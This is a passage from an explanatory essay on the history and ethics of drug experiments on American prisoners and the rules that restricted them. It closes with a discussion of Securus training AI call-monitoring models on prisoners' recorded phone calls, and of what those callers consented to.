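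Defenders of prison experiments often pointed out that prisoners were allowed to do dangerous jobs. Branson answered with two arguments from Charles Fried, a legal philosopher. The first is that a person's body is the person himself, not a possession like his car. The second is that a mountain climber risks his body by using his own skills to reach a goal he has chosen, while an experimental subject hands over his body so that other people can pursue their own goals.

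Marx Wartofsky, a philosopher at Boston University, compared research with paid work in more detail. He argued that a research subject sells control over the use of his body, for a stated purpose and a limited time, rather than the body itself, and that workers sell something similar every day. He also thought that most experiments were less dangerous than most hazardous jobs. His objection was again that a researcher pays for the risk itself, whereas a miner's risk is a by-product of the job.

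It isn't obvious that the researcher is paying for the subject to take a risk. A drug company testing a new painkiller wants to know how quickly the drug leaves the blood and what dose people can tolerate, and would prefer that nobody felt ill. As Wartofsky noted, the risk comes from not knowing what the drug will do, so it is a by-product here too. Fried's point about being used is the stronger part of the distinction. A miner contributes his strength and skill, but a subject may only have to lie still while someone takes his blood.

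Wartofsky compared this with prostitution, where he thought payment could degrade something closely tied to being human. He saw no clean solution, because medicine needed research and there would never be enough unpaid volunteers. As a practical step, he suggested organising research subjects, teaching them their rights and giving them seats on the bodies that reviewed experiments. He wrote that a committee to protect prisoners would "compound coercion with paternalism" if it had no prisoners on it. None of the National Commission's eleven members was a prisoner.

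The philosopher Joyce Mitchell Cook set a stricter test in a paper for a conference of minority representatives that the commission had arranged. She thought someone volunteers only if he shares the experiment's purpose. Prisoners mostly wanted money or relief, so she considered them volunteers in name only. But by this test, a student who joins a drug trial to pay the rent isn't a volunteer either. Cook was more persuasive against the idea that convicts could repay a debt to society by taking part, which the philosopher Hans Jonas had been willing to accept. She pointed out that this treats prison as an insufficient penalty for the crime. Someone who lies in a ward while others act on him also does little to make amends.

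### What the prisoners told investigators

The commissioners who visited Jackson in November 1975 spent most of the day talking to prisoners. Their staff had invited men whose names they drew from the prison's master list, and the commissioners met 80 who accepted, some individually and some in groups. Some had participated in drug studies and others had never taken part. The commissioners also met a group of men whom other prisoners had recommended.

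Participants mentioned better living conditions, a proper medical examination and a wish to help others, but the commissioners thought money was clearly the main reason for taking part. West had claimed, citing earlier research, that over half of prison volunteers wanted better living conditions. If the Jackson men were typical, decent paid jobs would have done more than better cells to make refusal easy. The men who stayed out of research had various reasons but did not mind others taking part. Nobody the commissioners interviewed wanted research to stop.

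According to a story the National Academies repeat, the leader of one of the groups told the visiting commissioners that men died at random in Jackson, and that the research unit was the only place in the prison where they didn't. He then asked, "Just what is it that you think you are protecting us from?"

The commission never had a good answer to this question where physical safety was concerned. If the leader was right, closing the unit would have made some men less safe. But his description also supports the critics, because someone who agrees to take a drug because the research ward is the only place he won't get stabbed has not agreed under free conditions. Both points can be true, since a badly constrained choice can still be the best one available. The obvious remedy was to make the rest of the prison safer, but the commission had no power to do that.

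The University of Michigan researchers who studied the review committees also interviewed prisoners in early 1976, on a larger scale and more systematically. They aimed to interview about fifty research subjects in each of four prisons, picked at random from around nine sampled projects per prison. The researchers who ran the projects, or prison officials, sent each man a letter, and those willing to talk returned it to the interviewer or the warden's office. The interviewers did not pay the men. They estimated that at least three-quarters of the selected men who were still in the prison agreed to talk. They interviewed 181 subjects, but slightly fewer individual men, because some had been in several of the sampled projects.

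Nearly all the subjects said they had taken part voluntarily, and about 90 percent would have joined another experiment. Of the 180 who answered a question about whether the explanation they received was clear, 179 said it was. About 97 percent thought it was also accurate. About a third had expected some risk, and a few had problems they had not fully expected. One man with an eighth-grade education complained that he "got the run-around" when he asked questions.

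The written consent forms looked much worse. The Michigan researchers analysed 41 and found that about four-fifths of the longer ones required college-level reading ability to follow the purpose of the study. The forms also tended to be harder to read when the investigator thought the study was riskier. Only 19 of the 41 stated that refusing would have no bad consequences, although 39 stated that the subject could withdraw. Investigators also explained the studies aloud, which probably accounts for some of the prisoners' satisfaction. In one prison the review committee insisted that anybody should be able to understand the description of the blood sample, so the investigator gave its volume in shot glasses. But someone can find an explanation clear without knowing what the doctor left out, and the men at Holmesburg had no idea what they were testing.

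The survey has a selection problem. People who distrust researchers, fear side effects or feel pressured are less likely to sign up, so a sample of subjects leaves out many of the people with the strongest objections. At Jackson, the pool of about 800 men was roughly 15 percent of the prisoners. If 90 percent of that pool wanted research to continue, they would still be less than 14 percent of all the prisoners.

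The interviewers did speak to 45 nonsubjects in two of the prisons. On average, they were less favourable to research than the subjects and disagreed more among themselves. Some said that nobody had asked them to take part, or that they would join if the benefits were bigger. Others feared serious harm or mistrusted the researchers, and some wanted to abolish the programme. The unanimity at Jackson therefore seems partly due to who accepted the commissioners' invitation, or to the men speaking in groups. Forty-five people in two prisons are too few to estimate how common opposition was.

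Selection matters less if the aim is to learn whether those who took part did so freely, because participants are the right people to ask. But it is unclear how much their answers can prove. Branson argued that not feeling coerced is different from being free, because freedom requires genuine alternatives and a contented man may have none. That is fair, but it means that no answer a prisoner could give would count in favour of his freedom, which is something of a problem for Branson's position. The answers also called for caution because the men were still in prison, prison officials had helped to contact them, and some of the replies went through the warden's office.

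Subjects were more likely than nonsubjects to have prison jobs, and among men with jobs, subjects worked slightly longer hours. This is some evidence against the idea that only desperate men signed up, since one would expect the opposite if lack of work had driven recruitment. The most likely explanation is that prison officials and researchers preferred reliable, better-educated men, who were also the ones who got jobs. But a prison job might pay so little that a man who had one still needed the research money.

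Later guidance puts more emphasis on who is asking. *Ethics of health research with prisoners in Canada* discusses Canadian research policy, which treats undue influence as the effect of unequal power on whether consent is voluntary. Even a small offer can therefore be a problem if the person making it has power over the prisoner. *Determining the Prevalence and Incidence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Prisons in England*, the plan for a coronavirus survey, kept prison staff out of the consent process. An independent tester would take consent, fellow prisoners would be available to discuss the study, and an information sheet would state that refusing could not affect care or parole. Fewer than half of the 1976 American forms had offered any such assurance.

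These are sensible precautions, but they don't measure how free prisoners feel. To find that out, an interviewer with no link to the prison would have to ask both prisoners who joined and prisoners who refused what they thought would happen if they said no. The Michigan survey came close, but it included few nonsubjects, and they came from only half of the prisons where subjects were interviewed.

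### Who should carry the burden

The National Commission's other argument applies even if every prisoner's consent is valid. Suppose a company needs 100 people for a tedious and fairly safe study. It could recruit from the whole city, but it takes all 100 from the prison because prisoners are nearby, cheap and unable to leave. Every man agrees freely and nobody gets hurt. The commissioners would still have objected, because the company placed the whole burden on prisoners for reasons unrelated to what they deserve or need.

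The commissioners said that protecting prisoners from danger was not their main purpose, and that the risks of research might be rather small compared with those of other jobs. Arnold had told them that his centre's insurance rates were based on data showing that phase 1 volunteers faced only slightly more risk than office secretaries, and about a ninth of the risk that miners faced. Figures like these could easily miss an illness that appeared years later. But the fairness argument would hold even if the figures were correct, because the commissioners wanted the burdens shared fairly "no matter how large or small".

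They worried that researchers could offer a ready supply of deprived people studies that better-off people would refuse, and that officials or powerful prisoners could manipulate who got in.

At Jackson, two weeks after the visit, the commission's staff used the prison's daily roster to compare the 792 men then in the research pool with a random sample of other prisoners. Almost 68 percent of prisoners outside the pool were black, compared with about 31 percent of those in it. In a prison of 5,200, that means roughly one in 13 black prisoners was in the pool, compared with more than one in four of everyone else. A researcher at the University of Maryland reported a similar pattern at a prison in Jessup.

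If research was a burden, white prisoners bore most of it. But the men in the pool valued taking part, and some complained that officials arbitrarily kept certain prisoners out. On that view, black prisoners were missing one of the better ways to earn money at Jackson. The commissioners recognised that the figures did not settle the question of fairness, because the benefits had to be distributed fairly too.

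The whole country uses new drugs, so the fair comparison for the burden of testing them is with the whole country. Black people were about 11 percent of Americans at the time, so even the Jackson pool contained nearly three times their share. But a paid place in a study is also a benefit that prisoners compete for among themselves. Compared with other prisoners, black men had far less than their share of these places. The burden and the benefit could both be unfairly distributed, since black Americans were more likely to end up in a prison where companies tested drugs and, once there, less likely to be paid for taking part.

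The roster doesn't explain why black men were underrepresented in the pool. Men in the pool were older and had been at Jackson for almost two years on average, compared with about one year for the others, so time served may account for some of the difference. Officials may have discriminated, or black prisoners may have been warier of the researchers. Over 200 people attended the commission's minority conference in January 1976. One of its two workshops on prisons called for a moratorium on nontherapeutic medical research in prisons and the other for a ban on all biomedical research there, so evidently neither saw recruiting more black men as the solution.

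The Jackson figures limit what the fairness argument can justify, without refuting it. The argument still gives a company a good reason to stop drawing most of its subjects from prisons, but a much weaker reason to turn away a prisoner who wants to join a study alongside free people on the same terms. The National Commission more or less accepted this, writing that prisoners should not lose the opportunity to take part if the pressures eased and the burdens were shared more fairly.

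Closing prisons to researchers doesn't guarantee a fairer distribution either. Most of Arnold's free volunteers were unemployed former prisoners, so the burden still fell on the same sort of men. A vaccine centre in Baltimore recruited on college campuses and paid $20 a day. Of the first 70 people to complete its studies, 36 had at least some college education and only 7 percent had been in prison. The difference probably came more from where the two centres recruited than from who was willing.

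### Without a body at risk

Some of these arguments collapse if the researcher wants a recording or a day's work instead of a blood sample. Others hardly change.

The claim that prison distorts choices does not depend on physical risk. A man who can't earn money elsewhere, or who is afraid to annoy the staff, is in the same position whether someone asks him to take a pill or read phrases into a phone. But the risk may affect how free his answer has to be. Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, and three colleagues had proposed that the more dangerous an experiment was, the closer its setting should be to ordinary freedom. On this approach a harmless request needs less protection, and a halfway house might need no special safeguards, but some prisons might be too coercive for even the safest study.

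Branson objected that the scheme treats consent only as a protection against injury. If people owe it to each other to ask permission as a matter of respect, they owe it even when the request is harmless. Branson is right about the need to ask, but Jonsen's approach seems better for deciding how elaborate the safeguards should be. A company that builds a product from a prisoner's phone calls should ask the prisoner's permission even if listening to the calls does no harm.

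Branson's point about reversibility also still applies in part. He was thinking of lasting effects on the body, but a prisoner can't take back a conversation that investigators have heard or a developer has used to train a model.

The distinction between selling risk and doing risky work gives no reason to object to a prisoner labelling images, because he is using his own abilities, much as the mountain climber does. Recordings of prisoners' calls are harder to classify. They involve no bodily invasion, and Fried thought that selling blood intruded too little to matter. But the speaker is used as material for someone else's purposes without doing anything towards them, which is close to what bothered Fried and Cook about experiments.

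The fairness argument applies even without physical risk, and it may be stronger for recordings than it was for drug trials. At Jackson, the men got paid and participants complained that officials kept some prisoners out, which made it hard to describe the research simply as a burden. Prisoners would probably not complain that a phone company had left their calls out of its training data. Paid labelling is closer to the Jackson case, because prisoners may well want the work and the officials who choose the workers can hand it out as unfairly as places in a drug trial.

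## How the experiments were restricted and what replaced them

In 1975, drug companies named 14 prisons and jails where they tested drugs on prisoners. By March 1981, research under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses new drugs, was going on at only three prisons, according to the FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Prisoners Used as Subjects in Research* (1981). No federal rule had forced the companies out. The FDA had written one, but it never came into force. Bad publicity, state bans and the prospect of regulation were probably enough to make most companies leave.

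### Exposure, hearings and bans

In July 1969 the *New York Times* published Walter Rugaber's article "Prison drug and plasma projects leave fatal trail". The National Academies count it among a series of exposés that came before the federal inquiry. In 1973 Jessica Mitford, an investigative journalist already known for a book on the American funeral industry, published an article in the *Atlantic Monthly* and a book, *Kind and Usual Punishment*.

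Reiter retells some of Mitford's cases. In one, a doctor affiliated with the University of Iowa fed five prisoners a liquid without vitamin C through stomach tubes for months until they developed scurvy, a disease doctors had known for generations how to prevent. His 1971 article recorded hair loss, bleeding in the skin and permanent nerve damage.

Mitford also reported that prisoners worked as technicians and nurses in the research units at Jackson for between 30 cents and $1.25 a day. She said Upjohn and Parke-Davis had paid for the buildings and then transferred them to the state in exchange for tax breaks. So the state owned the units while its corrections department approved the studies inside them, a poor arrangement for independent supervision.

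In late 1973 a Senate health subcommittee heard critics of prison experiments complain of secrecy, danger and exploitation, and supporters describe how closely researchers could monitor people in a prison. The timing favoured the critics, because the public had recently learned that government officials had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in black men at Tuskegee, Alabama. In July 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created the National Commission and instructed it to study prisoners in particular.

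By the summer of 1975, eight states had banned biomedical research in their prisons without waiting for the commission. One passed a law, six adopted policies through their corrections departments, and one declared a moratorium. The bans made without legislation were easy to reverse but also quick to impose. Reiter adds that lawsuits by prisoners made prison administrators aware of how much a failed experiment could cost them.

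A House subcommittee held hearings in 1975 on a bill to ban medical research in federal prisons and in states that took certain federal money. The federal half of the bill became largely unnecessary in March 1976, when Norman Carlson, director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons, announced that the bureau would end all biomedical research on its prisoners. In practice this meant closing the addiction programme at Lexington, the only such research the bureau had reported the previous summer. The drug industry also lost the support of prison officials that year, when the board of their professional body, the American Correctional Association, called for an end to drug experiments on prisoners (*Prisoners as Research Subjects*).

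### The National Commission's conditions

The National Commission made five recommendations in October 1976. Under the first, researchers could study prisons, prisoners and the effects of imprisonment if the risk was minimal and the subjects suffered no more than inconvenience. Under the second, they could test practices that were reasonably likely to improve the individual prisoner's health or well-being.

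The commissioners told review committees to be wary of behavioural programmes that claimed to help prisoners, because making a man obey prison rules doesn't necessarily help him. The Bureau of Prisons had recently abandoned such a programme, called START, after a year and a half of criticism and court challenges. Its staff put men in solitary confinement with only a Bible to read, and allowed them more to read as their behaviour improved.

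The third recommendation covered everything else, including phase 1 drug trials. A researcher who wanted to use prisoners for such work had to prove three things:

1. The research met an important social and scientific need, and there were compelling reasons to do it on prisoners.
2. Involving prisoners was fair.
3. The prisoners would have a high degree of freedom to refuse, and the prison would be open to outside scrutiny.

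The head of the responsible federal department had to certify all three after consulting a national ethics body.

Under the fourth recommendation, all prison research would need competent investigators, adequate facilities and a review committee that included prisoners or their advocates. The fifth would allow existing projects without certification to continue for up to a year.

The commissioners listed what freedom and openness would require. Prisoners had to be able to write to outsiders without censorship and speak to lawyers in confidence. A grievance committee had to include prisoners elected by other prisoners. The prison also had to meet 17 standards for living conditions. It could not hold more people than it was designed for. It had to offer a single cell to anyone who wanted one, and, as far as security allowed, prisoners should be able to lock their own cells. It also had to provide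 working toilets, regular showers, frequent visits and enough trained staff to keep people safe.

The standard most relevant to consent was that prisoners who wanted a job should be able to find one that paid about as much as research. Since most volunteers wanted money, this would have made it much easier for them to turn a study down. But if the prison factory had enough jobs, a company could also comply by paying its subjects as little as the factory paid. Prisoners would then have had less inducement to volunteer, but those who did would still have been exploited.

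To get round this, the commissioners suggested that Eli Lilly, which paid free volunteers $7 a day and prisoners $3, should pay $7 for everyone. The prisoner would still receive about $3, and the other $4 would go into a fund that prisoners helped to manage, perhaps to raise wages across the prison. Or the company could send the $4 to his family or keep it for him until his release. The fund is unfair to the man who takes the drug, because others share his pay. Saving the money for him is fairer, but it could tempt prisoners to join long studies so that they leave prison with some cash.

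Some commissioners opposed all nontherapeutic research on prisoners and accepted these conditions as a compromise. Others wanted to let prisoners join trials at outside clinics, alongside free people and for the same wages. Their colleagues objected that a pleasant clinic would tempt someone in an unpleasant prison even more.

### Subpart C

The commission's recommendations were not binding until the government turned them into rules. In its *Proposed Regulations on Research Involving Prisoners* (1978), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare doubted that any existing prison could meet the commission's conditions. It also could not think of an exception that was both practical to administer and likely to protect prisoners. It therefore proposed to ban the research that the commission would have allowed under those conditions.

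The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the final version that November in *Additional Protections Pertaining to Biomedical and Behavioral Research Involving Prisoners as Subjects* (1978). People in the field call it Subpart C, after its place in the department's regulations. After reading 57 public comments, officials had relaxed the proposal slightly to allow some studies of problems common among prisoners and some trials in which a comparison group might not benefit.

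| Kind of research | National Commission, 1976 | Subpart C, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk studies of prisons, imprisonment and its causes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Research likely to improve the subject's own health or well-being | Allowed | Allowed, but if a control group may not benefit, the head of the department must first consult experts and publish a notice |
| Research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis | Needed federal certification unless it fitted one of the rows above | Allowed after the head of the department consults experts and publishes a notice |
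| Phase 1 trials and other nontherapeutic research | Allowed only with federal certification | Banned |

The ban was simpler than the commission's scheme and harder to evade. Officials also no longer needed the 17 living standards, which applied only to the research they were banning. Under the commission's scheme, a warden who wanted research money would have had a reason to meet those standards. That incentive was probably weak, because a company could usually find subjects elsewhere for less than the cost of rebuilding a prison.

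Subpart C also gave extra duties to the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve a study on people before it begins. At least one member must be a prisoner or a suitable prisoner representative, and most of the other members must have no connection with the prison. One seat gives prisoners a say but not the power to block a study, as the prisoners' council at Vacaville could. The board can fill that seat with a representative who has never been in prison.

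Before approving a study, the board must find that:

1. The study belongs to one of the permitted categories.
2. Compared with ordinary life in the prison, the benefits are not so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks.
3. Volunteers outside prison would accept similar risks.
4. The selection of subjects is fair, and neither staff nor other prisoners can interfere with it arbitrarily.
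5. The subjects can understand the information the researchers give them.
6. The parole board will ignore participation, and every prisoner knows this in advance.
7. Researchers have arranged any follow-up care that subjects may need, taking account of how long each person will remain in prison.

Because of the second finding, prisoners with the worst medical care may be the hardest to offer anything better. A study that offers good care looks like a modest benefit in a decent prison but an overwhelming one in a bad prison.

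The department avoided a similar problem by defining minimal risk as the risk that healthy people normally meet in daily life or in routine examinations. *Prisoners as Research Subjects* takes "healthy people" to mean people outside prison. If the benchmark had been daily life at Jackson, where the prisoners' spokesman said men died at random, researchers could have classed far more dangerous experiments as minimal risk.

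Officials also recognized that information could harm prisoners. One commenter wanted a study to count as minimal risk whenever the researchers followed the confidentiality rules, even if a leak could do serious damage. The department refused, replying that leaks sometimes happen despite the rules and that a leak about a sexual assault in prison could endanger someone's life. It added that low-risk research should not collect data that could cause a prisoner more than minimal injury. Whether Subpart C covers the data now going into AI systems is a separate legal question.

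The commission said that anyone injured by research should receive treatment and compensation, and that consent forms should explain how to claim. The department postponed the question of compensation because it preferred to settle it for all research subjects together. Subpart C requires researchers to plan for follow-up care but does not require them to compensate injured prisoners.

### The drug rule that never took effect

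Subpart C covered only research that the department conducted or funded. Drug companies paid for their own trials, so Subpart C did not stop the testing at Jackson. The FDA therefore wrote a separate rule and published the final version in the Federal Register (1980).

The FDA aimed its rule at companies and researchers, not at state prisons. The rule would have barred them, except in limited circumstances, from using prisoners in FDA-regulated trials of new drugs and medical devices, which would have ruled out phase 1 trials in prisons. The agency would also have refused data from such experiments when a company applied to market a product. The rule did not cover cosmetics, so it would not have applied to some of the patch tests that Kligman had run at Holmesburg.

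Companies argued that prisons provided unusually good control over an experiment. FDA officials replied that nobody had given them data showing that prisoners were necessary, and that even those who predicted trouble with phase 1 trials had not claimed that other subjects were impossible to find. The officials admitted that the National Commission had not explicitly recommended a ban, but argued that none of the research they were excluding could meet the Commission's first condition, a compelling reason to use prisoners.

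That was a reasonable judgement about the drug trials of 1980, since other countries tested drugs without using prisoners. But the commission would have let researchers try to prove that a study was an exception, while the FDA assumed there would never be one.

Two months later, on July 29, 1980, prisoners at Jackson and the Upjohn Company sued to invalidate the rule. Four prisoners brought the case, according to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. Upjohn had a financial interest because it had its own research unit at the prison. The prisoners may have had their own reasons for suing, since nobody the commissioners had interviewed at Jackson five years earlier wanted research to stop.

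The FDA first postponed its rule until five months after the court's judgment. Then, in a notice in the Federal Register (1981), it suspended the rule indefinitely, saying that people had questioned its need, usefulness and cost, and that defending a rule it was reconsidering would waste public money. In December 1981 the agency proposed a new version, in which it tried to avoid the paternalism of the old one. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) found that the FDA still had no equivalent of Subpart C. The agency's general rules on consent and review did cover drug trials in prisons.

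Even so, the unfinished rule may have had some effect. A phase 1 trial is an early step in a process that takes years, and a company planning one in 1979 knew that the FDA might soon forbid it to use prisoners. Upjohn and Parke-Davis eventually closed their units in Michigan. Bad publicity and state bans also discouraged companies from using prisoners, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the threatened rule.

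### Who took the prisoners' place

Arnold, the veteran prison researcher, had already begun testing drugs on free volunteers at his Quincy Research Center in Kansas City. They lived at the centre during a trial so his staff could control what they took and watch for side effects. Only about 1.5 percent dropped out.

Arnold's volunteers had some protections that prisoners lacked. His centre could insure them against injury under a scheme like workers' compensation, and they could return for an examination if they fell ill later. But most were former prisoners without steady work. Between 5 and 10 percent had taken part in his earlier experiments on prisoners, and for them the main change was that they now volunteered after their release.

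Eli Lilly's hospital unit in Indianapolis recruited from a similar group. Its free volunteers were mostly chronically unemployed men who heard about the programme and asked, often repeatedly, to join. They stayed in wings next to the prisoners' unit and took part in the same types of study. Research outside prison evidently still relied on people whose social standing was not much higher than that of prisoners.

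Other programmes recruited different groups of people. From 1954, the National Institutes of Health studied normal bodily functions in college students, Mennonites, Mormons and members of the Church of the Brethren. The religious volunteers regarded taking part as public service and received little more than travel and living expenses. Students could spend up to three months learning from scientists in the institutes' laboratories, which was useful to those planning a career in medicine.

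The vaccine centre in Baltimore that recruited on college campuses took unusual care over consent. Volunteers spent two days learning about vaccines and the coming study, then had to pass an examination on what they had learned before they could take part. A volunteer could withdraw after receiving the vaccine, but his $20 a day then stopped, and if there was a quarantine he had to stay on the sealed ward until the study ended.

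Researchers in other countries needed fewer healthy volunteers because they tested new drugs mostly on patients with the disease being treated. These patients had a chance of benefiting, unlike healthy prisoners and unemployed men. The commissioners suggested that Congress and the FDA examine whether American rules needed to require so many phase 1 tests in healthy people. Testing on patients was fairer than finding a new group of poor people to test, although it would not have suited every drug.

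### Prisoners with HIV

The reaction against experiments on healthy prisoners may also have discouraged trials of treatments for sick ones, which raise different concerns. In 1997 New York had an estimated 9,456 prisoners with HIV, more than any other American prison system, and eight of them, about 0.08 percent, were in clinical trials. The National Academies' report gives the figure as less than 0.001 percent, apparently mislabeling a proportion as a percentage.

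Eight prisoners is very few when a trial may be the only way to get a promising drug. Judging how unfair this was requires knowing what share of free patients were in trials. If it was 1 percent, equal access would have put about 95 of New York's prisoners in trials. If it was a tenth of 1 percent, equal access would have put in about 10, close to the actual number.

Subpart C allows research likely to improve a prisoner's health, so it did not prohibit these trials. The department said in 1978 that it intended no upper limit on the medical risk of such a study. The commission had said that a sick person should not lose access to an experimental treatment merely because he was in prison. So the rule's text alone can't explain the New York figure.

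The federal office that approves prison studies under Subpart C rejected few proposals. According to approximate figures from the Institute of Medicine, the office handled 408 proposals between January 2000 and October 2005. It certified 159 as research likely to improve the subjects' health or well-being, and it rejected six of the 408. Certification added three or four weeks on average. The number of proposals rose from 25 in 2000 to 106 in about the first nine months of 2005.

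These numbers include only the researchers who applied. Someone who wanted to test an HIV drug might have avoided prisons because of the extra IRB requirements, the difficulty of moving prisoners to a hospital, or a warden who didn't want the trouble. By one informed estimate, only about 15 percent of American institutions doing clinical research in the late 1990s included prisoners in their studies. Federal prisoners faced more obstacles. *Prisoners as Research Subjects* describes a policy under which a sick prisoner needed a recommendation from his doctor, approval from the health department and the personal agreement of the bureau's medical director.

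The charge of overcorrection is therefore persuasive about how institutions behaved, but less so about the ban on nontherapeutic research. Letting Upjohn test painkillers on healthy men at Jackson would not have helped prisoners in New York get HIV drugs, but a clearer route into trials for sick prisoners might have, without reopening the research units.

### The proposals of 2006

The health department asked the Institute of Medicine, the National Academies' medical branch, to review Subpart C. Its committee found that the rule covered little research on prisoners. Seventeen federal agencies followed the Common Rule, the general regulation for research on people that the government conducts or funds, but outside the health department only the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration had adopted Subpart C. The Bureau of Prisons used its own rules. The health department's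 own research was a very small part of the total. Research with no funding from any of the 17 agencies might have no federal protection.

The committee also thought that the permitted categories worked badly. Officials could not approve a study that fitted none of them, however useful it seemed, and researchers and prison officials were often unsure what the categories meant. The department had already addressed part of the problem in 2003 by waiving some requirements for low-risk studies of how common a disease is or what might cause it. Researchers could then include prisoners in such a study as long as it also included other people.

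The committee presented its report in August 2006. Reiter regards two of its proposals as the most important. The first was to extend oversight to more research and more kinds of confinement and create a public national registry of studies involving prisoners. The second was to replace the fixed categories with a case-by-case comparison of risks and benefits.

Subpart C already allowed riskier research that was likely to help the subject, but Prison Legal News' *Panel Suggests Using Prisoners in Drug Trials* reported the second proposal as a major loosening of the rules. It said that existing rules allowed prisoners into federally financed biomedical research only if the risk was minimal, and that the committee would allow greater risks if the study might benefit them. If well-informed people also thought the riskier research was prohibited, that may partly explain why so few researchers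 tried to do it.

Reiter supported more oversight but opposed the new test. She argued that nobody can accurately weigh a trial's benefits in a prison without decent healthcare, because almost any treatment looks good compared with none. She wanted prisons to meet minimum human rights standards first, and she would have counted only benefits to the individual prisoner. Her first condition raises the problem the National Commission could not solve. If prisons must improve before sick prisoners can join trials, some of those prisoners will wait a very long time. Counting only the prisoner's own benefit seems easier to defend, and it would not have kept people with HIV out of a promising drug trial.

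Reiter also gave an example of why oversight needed to reach beyond studies labelled as research. Between 2006 and 2008 a company called Hythiam (spelled Hythian in her article) contracted with jurisdictions in at least five states to treat defendants for drug addiction. Drug court judges sent people to its Prometa programme, which cost $15,000 per person and used three drugs, none of which the FDA had approved for treating addiction. At least one participant in Texas died; the court recorded the death as suicide, and it does not show that the drugs killed him. An unproven treatment under a private contract could bypass IRBs and the permitted categories if nobody classified it as research, and a defendant facing a judge might find it hard to decline.

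Little had come of the 2006 proposals by 2009, when Reiter was writing. She found a few newspaper editorials and three scholarly articles about them. A staff member at the Department of Health and Human Services office responsible for research protections told her that changing the rules would take an act of Congress. This is puzzling because the department had written Subpart C itself in 1978 and had waived parts of it in 2003. Columbia University's copy of *Additional DHHS Protections Pertaining to Biomedical and Behavioral Research Involving Prisoners* (1978) still cites the regulation of November 16, 1978 as its source and limits the rules to research that the department conducts or supports.

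## Recorded prison calls and messages

Before a drug trial could begin at Jackson, research staff had to call men in and explain it to them. Securus Technologies did not have to do this when it began building AI tools from prisoners' phone calls in 2023, because it already had the recordings. James O'Donnell reported in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025 that Securus had trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was working on others for particular states and counties. Much of the public information about the model comes from the company that sells it, through O'Donnell's interview with its president, Kevin Elder.

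### From the phone to the archive

A prison or jail normally hires one phone company to serve everyone it holds, so prisoners and their families can't switch to another if they dislike the company's terms. To make a call, a prisoner enters a personal identification number (PIN) linked to his account. He and the person he is calling hear a notice that the system records calls. The recording goes into an archive that investigators can search.

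Investigators once had to listen to recordings to find out what was in them, but software now does much of this work. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* describes the process at LEO Technologies, also known as LeoTech. Its Verus product takes in calls and messages from a prison's existing phone system, and Amazon's transcription service turns the speech into text. The Marshall Project found that Verus flagged keywords when the company began marketing it in 2017. Verus now uses language models to look for coded language, relationships and possible threats.

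A keyword search for "package" finds both a man arranging a drug delivery and a man asking whether his daughter's birthday present has arrived, and it misses anyone who calls the drugs "groceries". A language model can sometimes use the rest of the conversation to tell these cases apart. But prisoners' slang and codes vary from place to place, and a general-purpose model has probably seen few examples of them. That is presumably why Securus wanted seven years of real calls and is building separate models for separate states.

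Texas agencies can also buy Verus under a state purchasing agreement. LeoTech's *Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) Contract* offers automatic transcription of all authorised calls from a prison, with near real-time alerts about possible crimes and mental health crises. The Securus model is one of several products that monitor calls from prison, but it stands out because the company has openly said it trained the model on prisoners' calls.

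### Training and live monitoring

Securus has released few technical details. Developers usually adapt an existing language model for a job like this by training it further, either on plain transcripts or on calls that someone has labelled.

The second method needs labels, and the obvious source is the prison's own investigations. If Securus used those, the model would learn to identify calls that investigators found suspicious, which may not have been about crimes. A prison that mostly investigated one gang would have many labelled examples from that gang and few from anyone else.

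Elder told O'Donnell that investigators can run the finished model on randomly chosen conversations or on those of a particular suspect. It scans phone and video calls, text messages and emails, and flags passages for human agents to review. If a passage seems important, the agents send it to investigators at the prison or jail. Elder hopes to catch crimes while people are still contemplating them, according to Prison Phone Justice. Securus had been piloting the tools for about a year by then, but would not say where.

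Human review is a safeguard, but how much it protects people depends on how many flags are wrong. Suppose a prison system has 10,000 calls in a day, and someone is planning a crime in 20 of them. The model correctly flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 100 innocent calls. Roughly 85 percent of the flags are then false alarms, even though the model is very accurate.

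This could still be worthwhile for a prison with too few staff, because reading 118 flagged passages is much easier than listening to 10,000 calls. The harm falls mostly on the hundred people whose flagged private conversations a stranger reads. Little may come of a flag if the reviewer dismisses it, but if he doesn't, an investigator may question the prisoner about a joke.

Nobody outside the company has the real numbers. Elder said that Securus's monitoring had helped to disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, and to identify prison staff who smuggled contraband. But the company gave O'Donnell no case that its new AI models had uncovered. The successes Elder mentioned may well be genuine, and prisons have long caught people through recorded calls. These successes support recording and monitoring in general, but they don't show that a model trained on seven years of calls does better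 than a keyword search or an experienced investigator.

Securus has also advertised that infractions fell 22 percent at one prison or jail after the site installed the company's communications system. The figure appears in ISE Magazine's *Securus to Deploy Secure Communications Infrastructure Across Federal Bureau of Prisons*. This is weak evidence even that the system as a whole works, because infractions at a single site can fall for many reasons. A useful test of the AI would compare flagged calls with a random sample of unflagged ones and count how many in each group involved a crime.

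### What the callers agreed to

Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison reform group Worth Rises, told O'Donnell that the recording notice produces "coercive consent", because prisoners have no other way to talk to their families. She also objected that Securus charges prisoners for the calls and collects their data without paying them for it.

Her first objection combines two problems. A prisoner who hears the notice and keeps talking has accepted the recording under heavy pressure, but he has not accepted the training, because nobody mentioned it. A better notice would tell him what the company does with the recording, but he would still have no other phone to use, so he would also need a way to refuse the training and keep the phone call. Securus did not directly answer when O'Donnell asked whether prisoners could opt out. Leaving a recording out of training is easier than removing its influence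 from a finished model.

Her second objection is strong in most states, where prisoners or their families pay for calls. It doesn't apply where the state makes calls free, though prisoners there still get nothing for a recording that helps build a product. At Jackson, the drug company at least paid the prisoners, though the pay was low.

In the first of three points in its reply, Securus said it uses the data to find broad patterns and unlawful behaviour across the whole system, and isn't targeting individuals. This may be a fair description of training, where one man's call is a tiny part of the data, but it doesn't fit the finished tool well, since investigators can aim it at one person and every flag points to somebody's conversation.

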